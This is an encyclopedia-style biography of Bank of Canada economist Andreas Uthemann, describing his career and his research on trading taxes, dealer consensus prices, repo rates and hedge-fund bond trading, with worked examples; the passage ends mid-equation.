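# Andreas Uthemann: financial economist at the Bank of Canada

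## Training and posts in London and Ottawa

Andreas Uthemann is a financial economist at the Bank of Canada, the country's central bank, and a principal researcher in its Financial Markets Department. He studies how financial markets are organised and what traders know about one another. Readers outside that field are most likely to know him for his work with Jon Danielsson, a finance scholar at the London School of Economics (LSE). The two have written about artificial intelligence and financial crises since 2017. Most of Uthemann's research papers are on other subjects, including taxes on trading and the Canadian markets for government bonds and repo (short-term loans in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back).

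### The basic concepts

His main field is market microstructure, the study of how trading rules, traders' information and dealers' behaviour determine prices and how easy it is to trade. His work with Danielsson concerns a related subject, systemic risk, which is the risk that the whole financial system fails and harms the wider economy.

Suppose three dealers trade a contract that pays out if share prices fall a long way over the next ten years. They trade it over the counter, which means directly with each other and with clients, without a central exchange. Trades are rare, so nobody can look up the price. The first dealer values the contract at 96, the second at 100 and the third at 104. Each valuation is a private signal, information that one trader has. The first dealer offers to buy from clients at 95 and to sell to them at 97. If that dealer comes to suspect that some clients know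 more about the contract, he or she can widen the gap for protection, for example by buying at 93 and selling at 99. A client who buys and immediately sells back then loses 6 instead of 2. Explaining the size of that gap is a typical problem in market microstructure.

Suppose a service collects the three valuations and sends the average, 100, to all three dealers. The average is a public signal, meaning that every dealer sees it and knows that the others see it. The first dealer can work out that the other two value the contract at 102 on average, but still can't be sure it is worth more than 96, because the other two may both be using the same faulty formula. The average does reduce the first dealer's strategic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what other market participants believe and will do. Uthemann and Lerby Ergun, a colleague in London and later in Ottawa, wrote a paper on a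 real service of this kind. According to the Bank of Canada's summary, participants learn from the price data mainly about each other's valuations and less about the value of the security.

Strategic uncertainty does the most damage when prices fall. Suppose three dealers each bought one contract for 100, borrowing 85 to do so, and bad news lowers the market price to 90. The third dealer still expects to collect 95 by holding on. But if the other two sell first, the price will drop to 80, and the third dealer's lenders will force it to sell at that price. If *p* is the chance that the others sell, holding on brings in 95(1 − *p*) + 80*p* = 95 − 15*p* on average, while selling now brings in a certain 90. Selling is better whenever *p* is greater than one third. So the dealer may sell even if it still thinks the contract is worth as much as before, and the other two face much the same calculation.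 If all three rush to sell, the late ones get 80 and cannot repay the 85 they owe. A single default like this hurts one lender. Systemic risk is the danger that such defaults happen together, and that the lenders they hurt stop giving credit to firms and households that had nothing to do with the contract.

### University College London and the Systemic Risk Centre

In a CV dated December 2022, Uthemann (2022) says he received his PhD in economics from University College London (UCL) in June 2015. He was there by 2010, when the economics department named him an outstanding teaching assistant, as it did again in 2011. His CV does not name his supervisor, but RePEc Genealogy, a database of who advised whom in graduate school, lists Antonio Guarino. Anyone may propose changes to that database, so an entry in it is weaker evidence than a university record, but this one is easy to believe. Guarino's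 personal page, *Antonio Guarino*, lists him as professor of economics at UCL and co-director of its Centre for Finance, and Uthemann is a research affiliate of that centre. The two also wrote a paper with Marco Cipriani on taxes on financial transactions, and its earliest listed version dates from 2015, the year of the degree. The thesis may well have overlapped with that paper, but this is a guess, since neither its title nor its subject appears in his CV, on his staff page or in the economics databases that list his work.

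In August 2014, before he had the degree, he became a research officer at the Systemic Risk Centre (SRC) at the LSE, where he stayed until July 2019.

The SRC was then about a year and a half old. According to the Systemic Risk Centre (2024), it grew out of the Financial Markets Group, which Mervyn King and Charles Goodhart had founded at the LSE in 1987. In 2001 Danielsson, Goodhart and five co-authors published a response to the draft of Basel II, a set of international rules on bank capital. They mainly objected that the draft treated risk as something that hits banks from outside. They argued that in a crisis much of the risk comes from how market participants respond to each other, which economists at the centre call endogenous risk. They also warned that the new rules would push banks towards making the same investment decisions in a crisis, which would destabilise the system the rules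 were meant to protect.

Few people took up the argument before the 2008 financial crisis, but money for it was much easier to find afterwards. In 2012 Danielsson and his LSE colleague Jean-Pierre Zigrand applied to the Economic and Social Research Council, a British public research funder, for a grant to set up a separate centre. The council gave £3,757,475 and the LSE brought the total to £5 million, which was to last until October 2017. The SRC opened on 16 January 2013 with Danielsson and Zigrand as co-directors, and both still held the post when the history appeared. The history acknowledges three grants from the council, so public money continued after the first grant ran out, a little over three years into Uthemann's time at the SRC.

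The centre studies how feedback within and between the financial, economic, legal and political systems creates risk. It divides its work into endogenous risk, the mechanisms that amplify a small shock into a large one, the effects of policy, and the measurement of risk. Its economists call the first of these their guiding philosophy. They argue that the reactions of market participants usually cancel out, because the same event leads some to sell and others to buy. Systemic risk appears when participants begin to react in the same way, as the three dealers do when each sells for fear of the others. Regulators can therefore make the whole system more fragile with a rule that makes each bank look safer on its own, if the rule leads all the banks to sell at once.

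The staff was small, and the directors liked to bring in lawyers, political scientists, computer scientists, and people from banks and regulators. Katja Neugebauer, a researcher there in 2014, recalls that on her second day Zigrand asked her to help organise a conference on ecology. In the same history, Uthemann remembers "an open-door and a meeting place" that combined strong academic research with an interest in less highbrow work. The centre commissioned this account for an anniversary, and the former staff quoted in it are sympathetic to the centre. Uthemann's output from those years does fit the description, though. In 2015, as LSE Research Online's *Uthemann, Andreas* shows, he co-wrote a column on the European Union's planned capital markets union with Danielsson, Neugebauer, Zigrand and the law professor Eva Micheler. That November he helped organise an LSE conference on systemic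 risk in over-the-counter markets. The centre published three of his working papers in its series between 2017 and 2020, the first of which he wrote alone.

Data and a collaboration on artificial intelligence, both from the London years, also shaped Uthemann's later work. The SRC had a partnership with Markit, a company that pooled banks' private price data so that participating banks could value their products. Uthemann and Ergun's paper on a pricing service deals with the same type of pooling, and in 2017 it won the award for best applied paper at the European meeting of the Econometric Society, an international association of economists. The work on artificial intelligence was with Danielsson and Robert Macrae, an associate of the centre. According to the SRC's history, it began in 2017, five years before their joint article came out in a journal.

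### The move to the Bank of Canada

Uthemann joined the Bank of Canada in August 2019 as a senior economist in the Financial Markets Department. That year he gave talks at nine institutions, including the Bank of Canada, the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve Board, as economists do when looking for a post. He has been a principal researcher since March 2022.

No later change of post has come to light. The Bank of Canada's staff page still listed him as a principal researcher in the same department in October 2026, as did his author profile at IMD, a Swiss business school, in September. On 27 November 2026, *Details about Andreas Uthemann* on EconPapers, a website that indexes economics research, listed the same two workplaces, the Bank and the SRC, but Uthemann had not updated his details there since April 2025. The three Bank papers from 2026 listed on that page are better evidence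 that he still works in Ottawa.

A central bank has practical reasons to employ people who study markets. According to the Bank of Canada's *Financial markets* page, the Bank's policy rate affects interest rates and the exchange rate mainly through the markets for money, bonds, currencies and other assets. If one of those markets stops working properly, a change in the policy rate may not affect borrowers as intended. As the federal government's fiscal agent, the Bank also takes part in auctions of government securities.

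The Financial Markets Department has long combined operations with analysis. According to a Bank of Canada web page archived in 2006, its operational duties included implementing monetary policy, managing the government's cash and foreign exchange reserves, and selling government debt to large investors. Its analysts watched the markets in support of those tasks, and its researchers published work on the efficiency and stability of Canadian capital markets. The division of duties may have changed since then, but the department still combines research and policy. According to the Bank's *Senior Management* page, Miguel Molico, the department's senior research director since February 2024, leads both.

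For a researcher, this means that many questions come from the Bank's own operations. The Bank publishes the Canadian Overnight Repo Rate Average (CORRA), a benchmark for the cost of borrowing overnight against securities. According to the Bank's job advertisement for a *Trader Analyst or Senior Trader Analyst*, a team of market specialists helps produce CORRA and advises the government on its debt strategy. When CORRA drifts away from the Bank's target rate, people at the Bank need to know why, and Uthemann co-wrote a 2025 paper on that question. In a 2026 paper, he and his co-authors examined whether hedge funds made government bonds harder to trade at the start of that year's war in the Middle East, a question that academic economists would not usually have to answer within months of the event.

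On paper, he has kept a loose tie to the SRC in London. He calls himself a research associate of the SRC in his CV and a research affiliate on his homepage, apparently with no difference in meaning. On RePEc, an index of economics papers where authors register their own affiliations, his are weighted 95% to the Bank of Canada and 5% to the SRC. RePEc uses these weights to divide an author's work among institutions in its rankings, so the 5% does not measure his working time. The SRC's history includes him in a list of research staff that also covers people who have left, and elsewhere describes him as "formerly of the SRC".

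On 27 November 2020, the SRC and the Bank of Canada held a joint workshop on how financial markets had responded to governments' Covid-19 measures.

 

The Systemic Risk Centre (2020) lists four organisers: Mattia Bevilacqua and Lukas Brandl-Cheng of the SRC, and Ergun and Uthemann, who each gave both institutions as their affiliation. The event was held because the measures were unprecedented, so nobody had been able to test them, and because countries had responded differently enough for researchers to compare the results. Zigrand opened the afternoon and Danielsson closed it. Two of the four talks were about the stock market during the pandemic and one was about exchange rates. Uthemann gave the other, "Covid-19 and Long Term Market Risk". It may have led to his paper, now on the Bank's staff page, on how the Federal Reserve's actions in 2020 changed investors' fear of large price falls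 over horizons of up to ten years.

### The public record

Almost everything public about Uthemann's career comes from his December 2022 CV, a few short staff and author pages, and lists of publications. He wrote or supplied much of this himself. That is only a minor concern for dates and job titles, because the sources agree with each other and an employer's page confirms his current post.

The publication lists need more care because each is incomplete. His RePEc record includes the 2022 article on artificial intelligence with Danielsson and Macrae, but lacks the two papers he and Danielsson wrote on the subject in 2023 and 2025. A reader who relied on that record alone would think he had written about artificial intelligence only once. The LSE's repository has the 2025 article but not the 2023 paper, which the SRC's history describes at some length. The repository also lacks his studies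 of Canadian markets.

Even combined, the lists leave gaps. The CV includes no education before the PhD and no employment before August 2014. It stops at the end of 2022, so any talks, awards or committee work since then are harder to trace. Nearly all of his papers have co-authors, and the lists do not show who did which part.

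## Theory and estimated models of trading

Uthemann's CV lists two working papers without co-authors, both on subjects that economists usually study with theory. In "Competitive Screening of Customers with Non-Common Priors", published by the Systemic Risk Centre in 2017, he asks why competing firms offer so many different contracts for what looks like the same product or service. Screening means offering customers a menu of contracts so that their choices reveal something about them. For example, an insurer may offer a cheap policy with a large excess, which appeals mainly to people who expect few accidents. People have non-common priors when they start from different beliefs, not just different information. A driver may think an accident less likely than the insurer does, and still think so after seeing the insurer's statistics. The title suggests that Uthemann attributes the variety of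 contracts to such disagreements.

The CV gives only the title of the other paper, "Pre-emption & Delay: Debt Financing with Rollover Risk". Rollover risk is the danger that a borrower cannot replace a loan when it falls due. "Pre-emption" suggests lenders who hurry to pull out before the others, as the three dealers hurried to sell.

His two main studies with data also start from theory, but he and his co-authors fitted it to actual orders and prices. In this method, called structural estimation, economists write down a model of how people behave, find the version that best matches the data, and use it to calculate the effect of an untried policy.

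### A tax on trading

In August 2012 France introduced a 0.2% tax on purchases of large companies' shares. Italy followed in 2013 and Spain in 2021. Supporters of such taxes, from Keynes onwards, have argued that they mainly discourage noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to what a share is worth, and so should make prices steadier and more accurate. Opponents reply that a tax also drives away informed traders, and that prices are accurate only because those traders take part. The outcome depends on which group stops trading first, which theory alone can't determine.

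Comparing markets before and after a tax can show how trading volume changed. After Sweden's tax of 1986, for example, 60% of the trading in the eleven most traded Swedish shares moved to London. But such a comparison cannot show directly whether prices moved closer to what the shares were really worth, because nobody can observe that value.

In *Financial Transaction Taxes and the Informational Efficiency of Financial Markets* (2019), Cipriani, Guarino and Uthemann avoided the problem by using a model that includes the true value. Each morning there is some chance that news has changed the value of a share. If it has, some traders receive a private signal about the direction of the change. Traders reach a market maker (the firm that quotes prices) one at a time, and each can buy one share, sell one or do nothing. The market maker does not know which traders are informed or whether there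 is any news. It sets its asking price at the share's average value given that the next trader wants to buy, and its bid price at the average value given that the next trader wants to sell, so it expects to break even. After each trader's decision, it revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. A run of buy orders raises the price because buying is more common on days with good news.

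The effect of a tax depends mostly on two parameters. The first, τ, is the precision of the informed traders' signals and lies between 0 and 2. When τ is below 1, even the best signal leaves some doubt. When it is above 1, some signals leave no doubt, and when it is close to 2, this is true of nearly all signals. The second, ν, is the strength of the noise traders' motives, such as a need to hedge another investment, and lies between 1 and 2. In earlier estimated models of this type, noise traders bought and sold at any price, so a tax could not have deterred them. Here both groups can find a trade too expensive, and the noise traders tend to stop trading first if τ is greater than ν.

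The three economists fitted the model by maximum likelihood. For any choice of parameters, the model gives the probability that the next trader buys, sells or does nothing, given everything that has happened that day. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole day's sequence, and the estimates are the parameters that make the observed sequences most likely. All the data come from shares that were not subject to the tax, and the economists added the tax afterwards by calculation. At a tax rate ρ, informed traders buy only if they expect the share to be worth more than *a*(1 + ρ), where *a* is the asking price, and sell only if they expect it to be worth less than *b*(1 − ρ), where *b* is the bid.

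Suppose everyone knows there is news, and that it makes a share worth either 101 or 99 with equal probability. The market maker offers to sell at 100.02. An informed trader with a weak signal puts the chance of 101 at 55%, so the share's expected value to this trader is 100.10, and the expected gain from buying is 0.08. The trader still buys if there is a tax of 5 basis points (hundredths of a percent), which costs 0.05, but not if the tax is 10 basis points, because the cost of 0.10 exceeds the expected gain.

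A tax can also stop the price from correcting itself later in the day. Suppose the news is good, but by chance most early orders were sales, so the market maker now puts the chance of 101 at only 12% and the price is about 99.24. A trader with the same weak signal in favour of 101 would raise that chance to about 14%, which makes the share worth 99.29. The expected gain is less than 0.05, so even the 5-point tax deters the trade. If nobody has a better signal, no informed trader acts, and the price stays near 99 although the share is worth 101. Without a tax, small gains would keep informed traders in the market, and the price would eventually reach 101.

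When good and bad news are equally likely and τ is below 1, the tax that shuts out every informed trader from the start of the day is τ times the percentage price rise that good news brings. For Acotel, an Italian company, the team estimated τ at 0.29 and the rise at 0.63%, which gives a tax of about 18 basis points. To estimate the rise, they used only the part of daily price movements that was associated with trading, since the rest probably came from public news.

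### Opposite results in Milan and New York

The 2019 version covers 15 medium-sized companies on the Italian stock exchange, from June 2012 to February 2013. Their shares traded rarely, with a median of 21 trades a day, and the informed traders' signals were poor, pointing the wrong way 41% of the time for the median company. A tax therefore discouraged informed traders more than noise traders. With a tax of 5 basis points, prices were further from true values for every company but one, and on about 10% of days with news the price settled on the wrong side, as in the example.

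Three years later, Cipriani, Guarino and Uthemann (2022) reached the opposite main result. They kept the title and the core of the model but used 60 companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 2017, 15 from each quarter of the market by company size. This time nearly all informed traders knew whether the news was good or bad, and a tax discouraged noise traders more than informed ones. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the paper in 2022, with the same main findings in the abstract.

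| | Milan (2019 version) | New York (2022 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of informed traders' signals, τ | 0.37 | 1.89 |
| Strength of noise traders' motives, ν | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Trades per day | 34 → 8 | 3,661 → 2,125 |
| Informed share of trades on days with news | 62% → 0% | 1.7% → 1.8% |
| Average gap between price and true value | 12 → 15 | 32.4 → 29.9 |

Each arrow shows the simulated change from no tax to a tax of 20 basis points. The Milan figures are medians across companies, and the New York figures are for a share with the sample's median parameters. The gap is measured on a scale where the good-news and bad-news values are 100 apart.

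The New York gain in accuracy is small. As the price nears the true value, most informed traders have signals that agree with it, so they expect little profit and the tax deters them too. Many noise traders still want to trade against the price then, and for them the tax is a minor cost. The tax also prevents some trades. At 20 basis points, noise traders forgo 8.3% of their potential benefit from trading, a loss equal to 36% of the tax revenue.

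Most of the reversal comes from the change of sample. The signals, the noise traders' behaviour and the tax follow the same equations in both versions. The exceptions within each sample also fit this explanation. Landi, the one Italian company with precise signals (τ = 1.76), responded like the typical New York company, and a tax made its price more accurate. Five New York companies, four of them in the smallest quarter of the market, had a τ below 1 and responded like the typical Italian company. For a share with the median parameters of those five, a 20-point tax reduced the proportion of informed trades from 56% to 14% and doubled the gap between price and value. With the tax, the price had a 57% chance of getting stuck at a high level on days with bad news. For the smallest quarter as a whole, Cipriani and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as negative, but their simulated gap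 falls slightly, from 14.4 to 14.2.

It is less clear why signals in Milan look so poor. Perhaps people who traded small Italian shares did know less, but some of the difference in τ could also come from how the team counted decisions not to trade. The model requires data on these decisions, which no exchange records, so the economists counted every five minutes without a trade as one decision in Milan, and every second without a trade as one in New York. They tried other intervals, but only between one and five minutes in Milan and around one second in New York.

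The losses to noise traders also depend on why these traders trade, which Cipriani and colleagues interpreted differently in the two versions. In 2019 they allowed that noise traders might be wrong in thinking they had information. In 2022 they treated them as having a real need to trade, such as hedging. A trade that the tax prevents counts as a loss only under the second interpretation, because someone who was about to act on a mistake may be better off not trading.

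Some countries have introduced such taxes, which allows a partial check on the simulated volumes. The New York model gives a 42% fall in trading for a tax of 20 basis points. Colliard and Hoffmann, whose study Cipriani and colleagues cite, found that trading fell by about 10% on average after France introduced a tax at that rate, though it fell by 60% in the first month. In China, trading fell by 55% after a tax of 30 basis points. The model therefore gets the direction right, but its figure for volume is a rough guide. It also leaves out two responses that could matter a great deal. Traders in the model cannot move to another market, as they did in Sweden, or cut back on research when a tax makes knowledge less profitable. If they did less research, the small gain in accuracy could disappear.

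### What dealers learn from an average price

Uthemann's other estimated model is about banks that deal in over-the-counter options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a set date. Exchanges publish prices for share-index options that expire within about six months and have a fixed price close to the current level of the index. Options that run for years or have a fixed price far from that level trade mostly over the counter, without published prices.

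To fill the gap, dealers send their own estimates, usually at the end of each month, to Totem, a service of the SRC's partner Markit. Totem drops the highest and lowest estimates for each contract, averages the rest and returns this average, called the consensus price, within five hours. A bank whose estimate Totem rejects as poor does not receive the consensus price that month, so banks have a reason to estimate carefully.

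In *Strategic Uncertainty in Financial Markets*, Ergun and Uthemann (2022) studied banks' price estimates for options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from December 2002 to February 2015. They did not know the banks' names but could follow each one over time. On average, between 17 and 31 banks submitted a price for each contract.

The obvious way to measure the banks' uncertainty is to see how far their estimates differ, but this can mislead. If every bank has excellent information, the estimates agree. If every bank's information is worthless, each ignores it and falls back on what all of them already believed, and the estimates agree again. Ergun and Uthemann therefore modelled how each bank learns, for one contract at a time:

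θₜ = ρθₜ₋₁ + σᵤuₜ

sᵢₜ = θₜ + σ_η ηᵢₜ

pₜ = θ̄ₜ + σ_ε εₜ

In the first line, θ is the true value of the option, which changes from month to month (ρ here measures how persistent it is, and is not a tax rate). In the second, *s* is bank *i*'s private signal about that value. In the third, *p* is the consensus price, which equals the banks' average estimate, θ̄, plus noise. The random shocks are *u*, η and ε, and each σ sets the size of one. A bank sees its own signal and last month's consensus price, and uses them to estimate both θ and θ̄. Its likely error about θ is its valuation uncertainty, and its likely error about θ̄ is its strategic uncertainty.

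Estimating θ̄ is harder because a bank has to guess what the others think, which depends on what they think the others think, and so on. Ergun and Uthemann stopped after four rounds of this reasoning because further rounds hardly changed the estimates.

They could separate the two uncertainties because they had each bank's estimates over time as well as the average. If a bank's estimate was above the average last month and is still above it this month, the bank is relying partly on old private information. How quickly these gaps close shows how much weight banks give to news. Banks' reactions to the last consensus price show how much they trust it compared with their own signals.

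Banks were fairly sure of both the value and each other's estimates for options that also trade on exchanges, but not for the most obscure contracts. Option traders quote prices in volatility points, which express how much the index would have to fluctuate over a year to justify the price. At worst, a bank's 95% confidence range for its competitors' average estimate was 6.5 points wide, about half the value of the contract.

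Ergun and Uthemann then removed the consensus price from the model and recalculated what banks would know. Strategic uncertainty rose by up to 37%. The consensus price had reduced valuation uncertainty by at most about 4%. It adds little information about the value because it is a month old, while a bank's own signal is current. Because it is public, it is more useful for judging the other banks. A consensus price that revealed last month's true value exactly would have cut strategic uncertainty by up to about another 60% of its level without the service, and valuation uncertainty by up to 33%.

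These results bear on how regulators treat financial benchmarks. After banks manipulated major interest rate benchmarks, regulators pressed for benchmarks based on actual trades instead of expert estimates. But in March 2020, three of the four firms developing one type of interest rate benchmark could not publish for three days because there were too few trades. Averages of estimates can still be available at such times, and the results are a reason to value them even if they reveal little about what an asset is worth.

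The model reproduces the spread of the banks' estimates to within about 13%, and the results hold for 2002–2006 and 2007–2010 separately. This fit does not prove Ergun and Uthemann's assumptions that banks are fully rational, report their honest best estimates and all use the same pricing model. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Danielsson, Ergun and colleagues noted in their 2015 slides on the Totem data, *Valuation Uncertainty and Disagreement in OTC Derivatives Markets*, that dealers often have to value rarely traded contracts with a pricing model. If two banks use different models, their estimates can differ for years even when they have the same information, and that difference would be counted as private information in the 2022 study. The 37% figure for a market without Totem also assumes that banks would not look harder for information elsewhere if the service closed, so it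 may overstate the effect of closure.

Ergun and Uthemann (2020) released *Higher-Order Uncertainty in Financial Markets* through the SRC in June 2020, and the Bank of Canada issued a version that December as *Strategic Uncertainty in Financial Markets* (2020). Two years later the paper was under revision for the *Journal of Finance*. In June 2026 RePEc's *Andreas Uthemann* page still listed it only as a Bank of Canada working paper, so it had probably not appeared in a journal by then.

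## Evidence from market data at the Bank of Canada

At the Bank of Canada, Uthemann has also worked with records that identify who traded with whom, whereas the banks in the Totem data were anonymous. *The Dealer-to-Client Repo Market* (Adams, Fontaine and colleagues, 2025) uses records that give the dealer, the client, the amount, the interest rate, the security pledged and the length of each short-term loan. Since October 2019 the records have also included a standard code for each client firm, so researchers can tell hedge funds from pension funds.

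Economists can use such records to find out which funds sold bonds on a bad day, who lent to them and at what rate. The records alone do not establish causes. If hedge funds borrow more in the same months that interest rates rise, the borrowing may have raised the rates, or something else may have caused both. The records also do not include how a firm reached its decision, so a trade chosen by artificial intelligence looks the same as one chosen by a person.

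### The cash-futures basis trade

In a repo, the borrower sells a bond and later buys it back, and the difference between the two prices is the interest. If a fund sells a bond for $100 million today and buys it back tomorrow for $100,008,219, it has in effect borrowed $100 million overnight at 3% a year. If the fund fails to pay, the lender keeps the bond.

Hedge funds use repo to finance the cash-futures basis trade. A bond future is a contract to exchange a bond on a set date at a price fixed today. The prices of the future and the bond must converge by that date because the seller can deliver the bond. When the future is too expensive compared with the bond, a trader can buy the bond, sell the future and wait for the prices to converge.

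Suppose a bond that pays no interest in the next three months costs $100 million, and a future for delivery in three months sells for $100.8 million. A fund buys the bond with $2 million of its own money and $98 million borrowed through repo at 3% a year. It also deposits $1 million of its own with the futures exchange as margin, which is collateral against default. Three months later, it delivers the bond and receives $100.8 million. It gains $800,000 on the trade and pays $735,000 in repo interest, which leaves $65,000. That is less than 0.07% of the bond's price, but about 2.2% of the fund's own $3 million, or nearly 9% a year.

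The delivery price is fixed, so the final profit does not depend on whether bond prices rise or fall. But if the fund renews its repo every night and the rate rises by 0.27 percentage points, the profit is gone. If the bond and the future both rise by 2%, the fund must immediately pay about $2 million in cash on the future, while its gain on the bond brings in no cash until it sells the bond or borrows more against it. Exchanges may also ask for more margin. Between 28 February and 16 March 2020, margins rose by more than 30% on US Treasury note futures and more than doubled on bond futures, according to *Office of Financial Research*, an article in the trade publication The DESK. A fund that can't find the cash has to sell its bonds early, and if many funds do so together, bond prices fall.

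In 2024 Uthemann and his colleague Rishi Vala estimated how common the basis trade had become in Canada. Data on bond purchases don't show which ones are part of a basis trade, so they counted transactions on the Montréal Exchange in which two parties trade a bond and its future as a package. They assumed that each dollar of futures in these packages went with a dollar of federal government bonds. By this measure, basis trades came to $51 billion in April 2024. They accounted for just under 8% of trading in government bonds, up from 1% or 2% in 2016. If traders financed all of them with repo, basis trades rose from 1% to 2% of repo trading.

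The Bank of Canada used the same kind of measure in its 2024 review of financial stability. The measure includes some packages that have nothing to do with borrowing through repo, and it misses funds that buy the bond and sell the future separately.

Members of the exchange did about 60% of basis trading, partly to hedge their own stocks of bonds, and their clients did the rest. The futures data do not identify the clients, so Uthemann and Vala looked for a matching pattern in the bond market. On days when hedge funds traded 10% more ten-year bonds, clients did about 4% more basis trading in the ten-year future, a closer link than for any other group of investors. Hedge funds are therefore the most likely clients, but the evidence is indirect, because the same correlation would appear if hedge funds sold bonds to other investors who then sold futures to hedge them.

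### Why CORRA rose above its target

CORRA is the median interest rate on overnight repo loans against Government of Canada bonds. It covers loans among dealers and between dealers and their clients. In 2024 CORRA rose to 7 basis points above the Bank's target. The gap was small but persistent, and in response the Bank for a time supplied more than $8 billion a day through repo operations.

One possible cause was a shortage of settlement balances, the deposits that banks hold at the Bank of Canada and use to pay each other. The Bank had created a lot of them by buying bonds during the pandemic, and they were now declining. Banks that compete for scarce balances bid up the rate at which they borrow from one another. But Greg Adams, Evan Dudley, Jean-Sébastien Fontaine, Sofia Tchamova and Uthemann found that rates between dealers had stayed fairly close to the target, while rates for clients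 had risen much more.

The team considered two other explanations. Regulators require banks to hold capital against their lending, so a dealer whose bank is near its limit may charge more for a loan. Clients also deal with only about three dealers on average, and finding a new one is costly, which gives dealers bargaining power.

To compare the explanations, the team ran a regression on about 452,000 trades between dealers and clients from July 2020 to March 2025. For each trade, they calculated how much worse the client's rate was than the rate between dealers that day. They estimated how this markup changed with a typical (one standard deviation) change in each feature of the dealer or client. The markup was 0.3 basis points higher when the dealer's lending and borrowing were more out of balance, and 0.2 basis points higher when the dealer's bank was closer to its capital limit. Clients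 who made up more of a dealer's business paid 0.7 basis points less according to the paper, although its published coefficients imply about 0.5. When fewer banks held most of the settlement balances, the markup was 0.4 basis points higher.

These effects are small, and the regression explains almost none of the variation between individual trades (R² = 0.005). The effects also do not clearly rule out settlement balances as a cause. The weekly averages are stronger evidence against that cause, because the concentration of settlement balances no longer had a statistically significant effect in them, while closeness to the capital limit did.

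By the end of 2024, hedge funds had increased their net repo borrowing against government bonds by about $30 billion, and dealers had financed most of the increase from their own balance sheets instead of passing on cash from other clients. Over the whole period, each additional $1 billion of borrowing was associated with a 0.13 basis point increase in the gap between the rate hedge funds paid and the rate between dealers. For $30 billion, that comes to about 4 basis points, nearly all of the rise in what hedge funds paid. Adams and colleagues argue that the funds' demand drove the increase, because borrowing and rates both rose, as usually happens when borrowers want more. If dealers had simply become more willing to lend, rates would have fallen as borrowing grew.

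The team then recalculated CORRA from the summer of 2024 onwards without the hedge funds' borrowing. The average fell from about 5 basis points above the target to 2.5 below it. Leaving out the dealers with the largest settlement balances instead did not change the average.

This is good evidence of which trades pulled the median up, but it does not show what CORRA would have been if hedge funds had borrowed less. Most of the remaining client trades are loans of cash to dealers, which carry lower rates, so removing the borrowers automatically lowers the median. If hedge funds had borrowed less, dealers would also have had more room on their balance sheets and might have offered other clients different rates. A change in settlement times makes the hedge funds' effect even harder to isolate. On 27 May 2024 the Canadian bond market began to settle trades one day after they were agreed instead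 of two, which raised the share of client loans in CORRA just as hedge funds were borrowing more.

If the team are right, the Bank has limited power over such a gap. It can create more settlement balances, but it does not control dealers' bargaining power or the room on their balance sheets. The alternatives are to accept small deviations, change regulation or the organisation of the repo market, or find a way for the Bank's operations to influence clients' rates more directly.

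Pressure on CORRA returned in the autumn of 2025. In *A buoy on funding tides*, Fontaine, Tchamova and Maru (2026) again attribute it to clients' borrowing and dealers' limits. They report that the pressure eased after the Bank adjusted its longer repo operations and the gap between borrowers and lenders narrowed. Uthemann is not an author of that paper, but his Bank of Canada staff page includes a paper on settlement balances. These balances absorbed most imbalances in the repo market while the Bank was buying bonds, but far fewer by the time it had finished shrinking its holdings.

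### Hedge funds at the start of the 2026 war

Hedge funds now make over 40% of purchases at Canadian government bond auctions and account for about a quarter of trading between dealers and clients, according to the Bank of Canada's *Financial Stability Report 2026* (2026). In an article on hedge fund strategies, covered in Hedgeweek's *Bank of Canada flags financial stability risks from hedge fund bond trading*, Uthemann and Adrian Walton found that five funds do around 70% of the trading in some major strategies. They warned that bond sales could jump if one or two of these funds closed their positions quickly.

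According to the Bank of Canada, some globally active hedge funds rapidly reduced their borrowing and sold government bonds when war began in the Middle East in early 2026. At the same time, expectations of higher interest rates rose, and bonds briefly became harder to trade. Vincent Meh, Jabir Sandhu and Uthemann investigated whether hedge funds had contributed to the trouble in Canada and found no evidence that they had. In its summary, the Bank supports this finding by noting that hedge funds remained active in the auctions and that their other trading was broadly in line with their usual relative-value strategies, in which a fund buys one security and sells a similar but more expensive one.

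Both observations are evidence against a rush to sell Canadian bonds. They are compatible with the global picture if the funds that had to sell did so mainly in other countries. But the strain was brief, and the finding does not show what would happen if one of the five largest funds lost its financing.

RePEc lists a 2025 note by Uthemann, Vala and Jun Yang on how trading flows affect the prices of Canadian government bonds. In a longer paper the same year, the three and Ingomar Krohn studied how demand affects currency and bond risk premia, the extra returns investors require for taking risk. According to another Uthemann paper, on Canada's cross-border carry trade, changes in asset prices and exchange rates since 1990 have brought Canada gains of about three times its current-account deficit.

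### Fear of large price falls in 2020

Uthemann studied the US Federal Reserve's response to the pandemic with Danielsson, Ergun, Zigrand and Mattia Bevilacqua of the University of Liverpool. Their main data came from Totem, which now belongs to S&P Global, rather than from the Bank of Canada's records. They finished a first version in January 2021, two months after the joint workshop on Covid-19, and they thank the workshop's participants for comments.

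The Systemic Risk Centre (SRC) published the paper in December 2023 as *The calming of short-term market fear and its long-term consequences*, by Bevilacqua, Danielsson and colleagues. An August 2024 draft was titled *The impact term structure of central bank crisis interventions*, and the Bank of Canada released the current version in May 2026 as *Central Bank Crisis Interventions and the Term Structure of Market Fear*. All three versions have the same five authors, including Danielsson and Uthemann, so Danielsson correctly lists the SRC version among his own papers and the SRC correctly lists it among Uthemann's. The 2026 title page places Uthemann in the Bank's Financial Stability Department, but his staff page places him in Financial Markets.

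An option that pays out if the S&P 500 falls by half becomes more expensive when investors think such a fall is more likely. The team compared the prices of options that pay out after falls of different sizes and calculated how large a fall had a one-in-ten chance, as implied by those prices. They call this figure market fear, measure it in logarithms, and calculate it for periods from two weeks to ten years. On 19 March 2020 the figure for the following year was a fall of 56%, and a day later it was 52%.

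These figures are not forecasts, because option prices include a premium for protection against disaster, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. Market fear can therefore decline either because investors think a crash is less likely or because they are less anxious to insure against one.

Investors had often guessed what the Federal Reserve would do, so the team measured only the surprise in each announcement. They took 52 announcements from February to July 2020 and recorded how 12 market prices moved from 10 minutes before each one to 20 minutes after. They then used principal component analysis, a method for summarising many series that move together, to reduce the 12 price changes to three factors: the level of interest rates (*L*), the mood of the stock market (*M*), and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates (*S*). For each horizon τ, they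 estimated

ΔFear(τ) = α(τ) + γ_L(τ)*L* + γ_M(τ)*M* + γ_S(τ)*S* + controls + error

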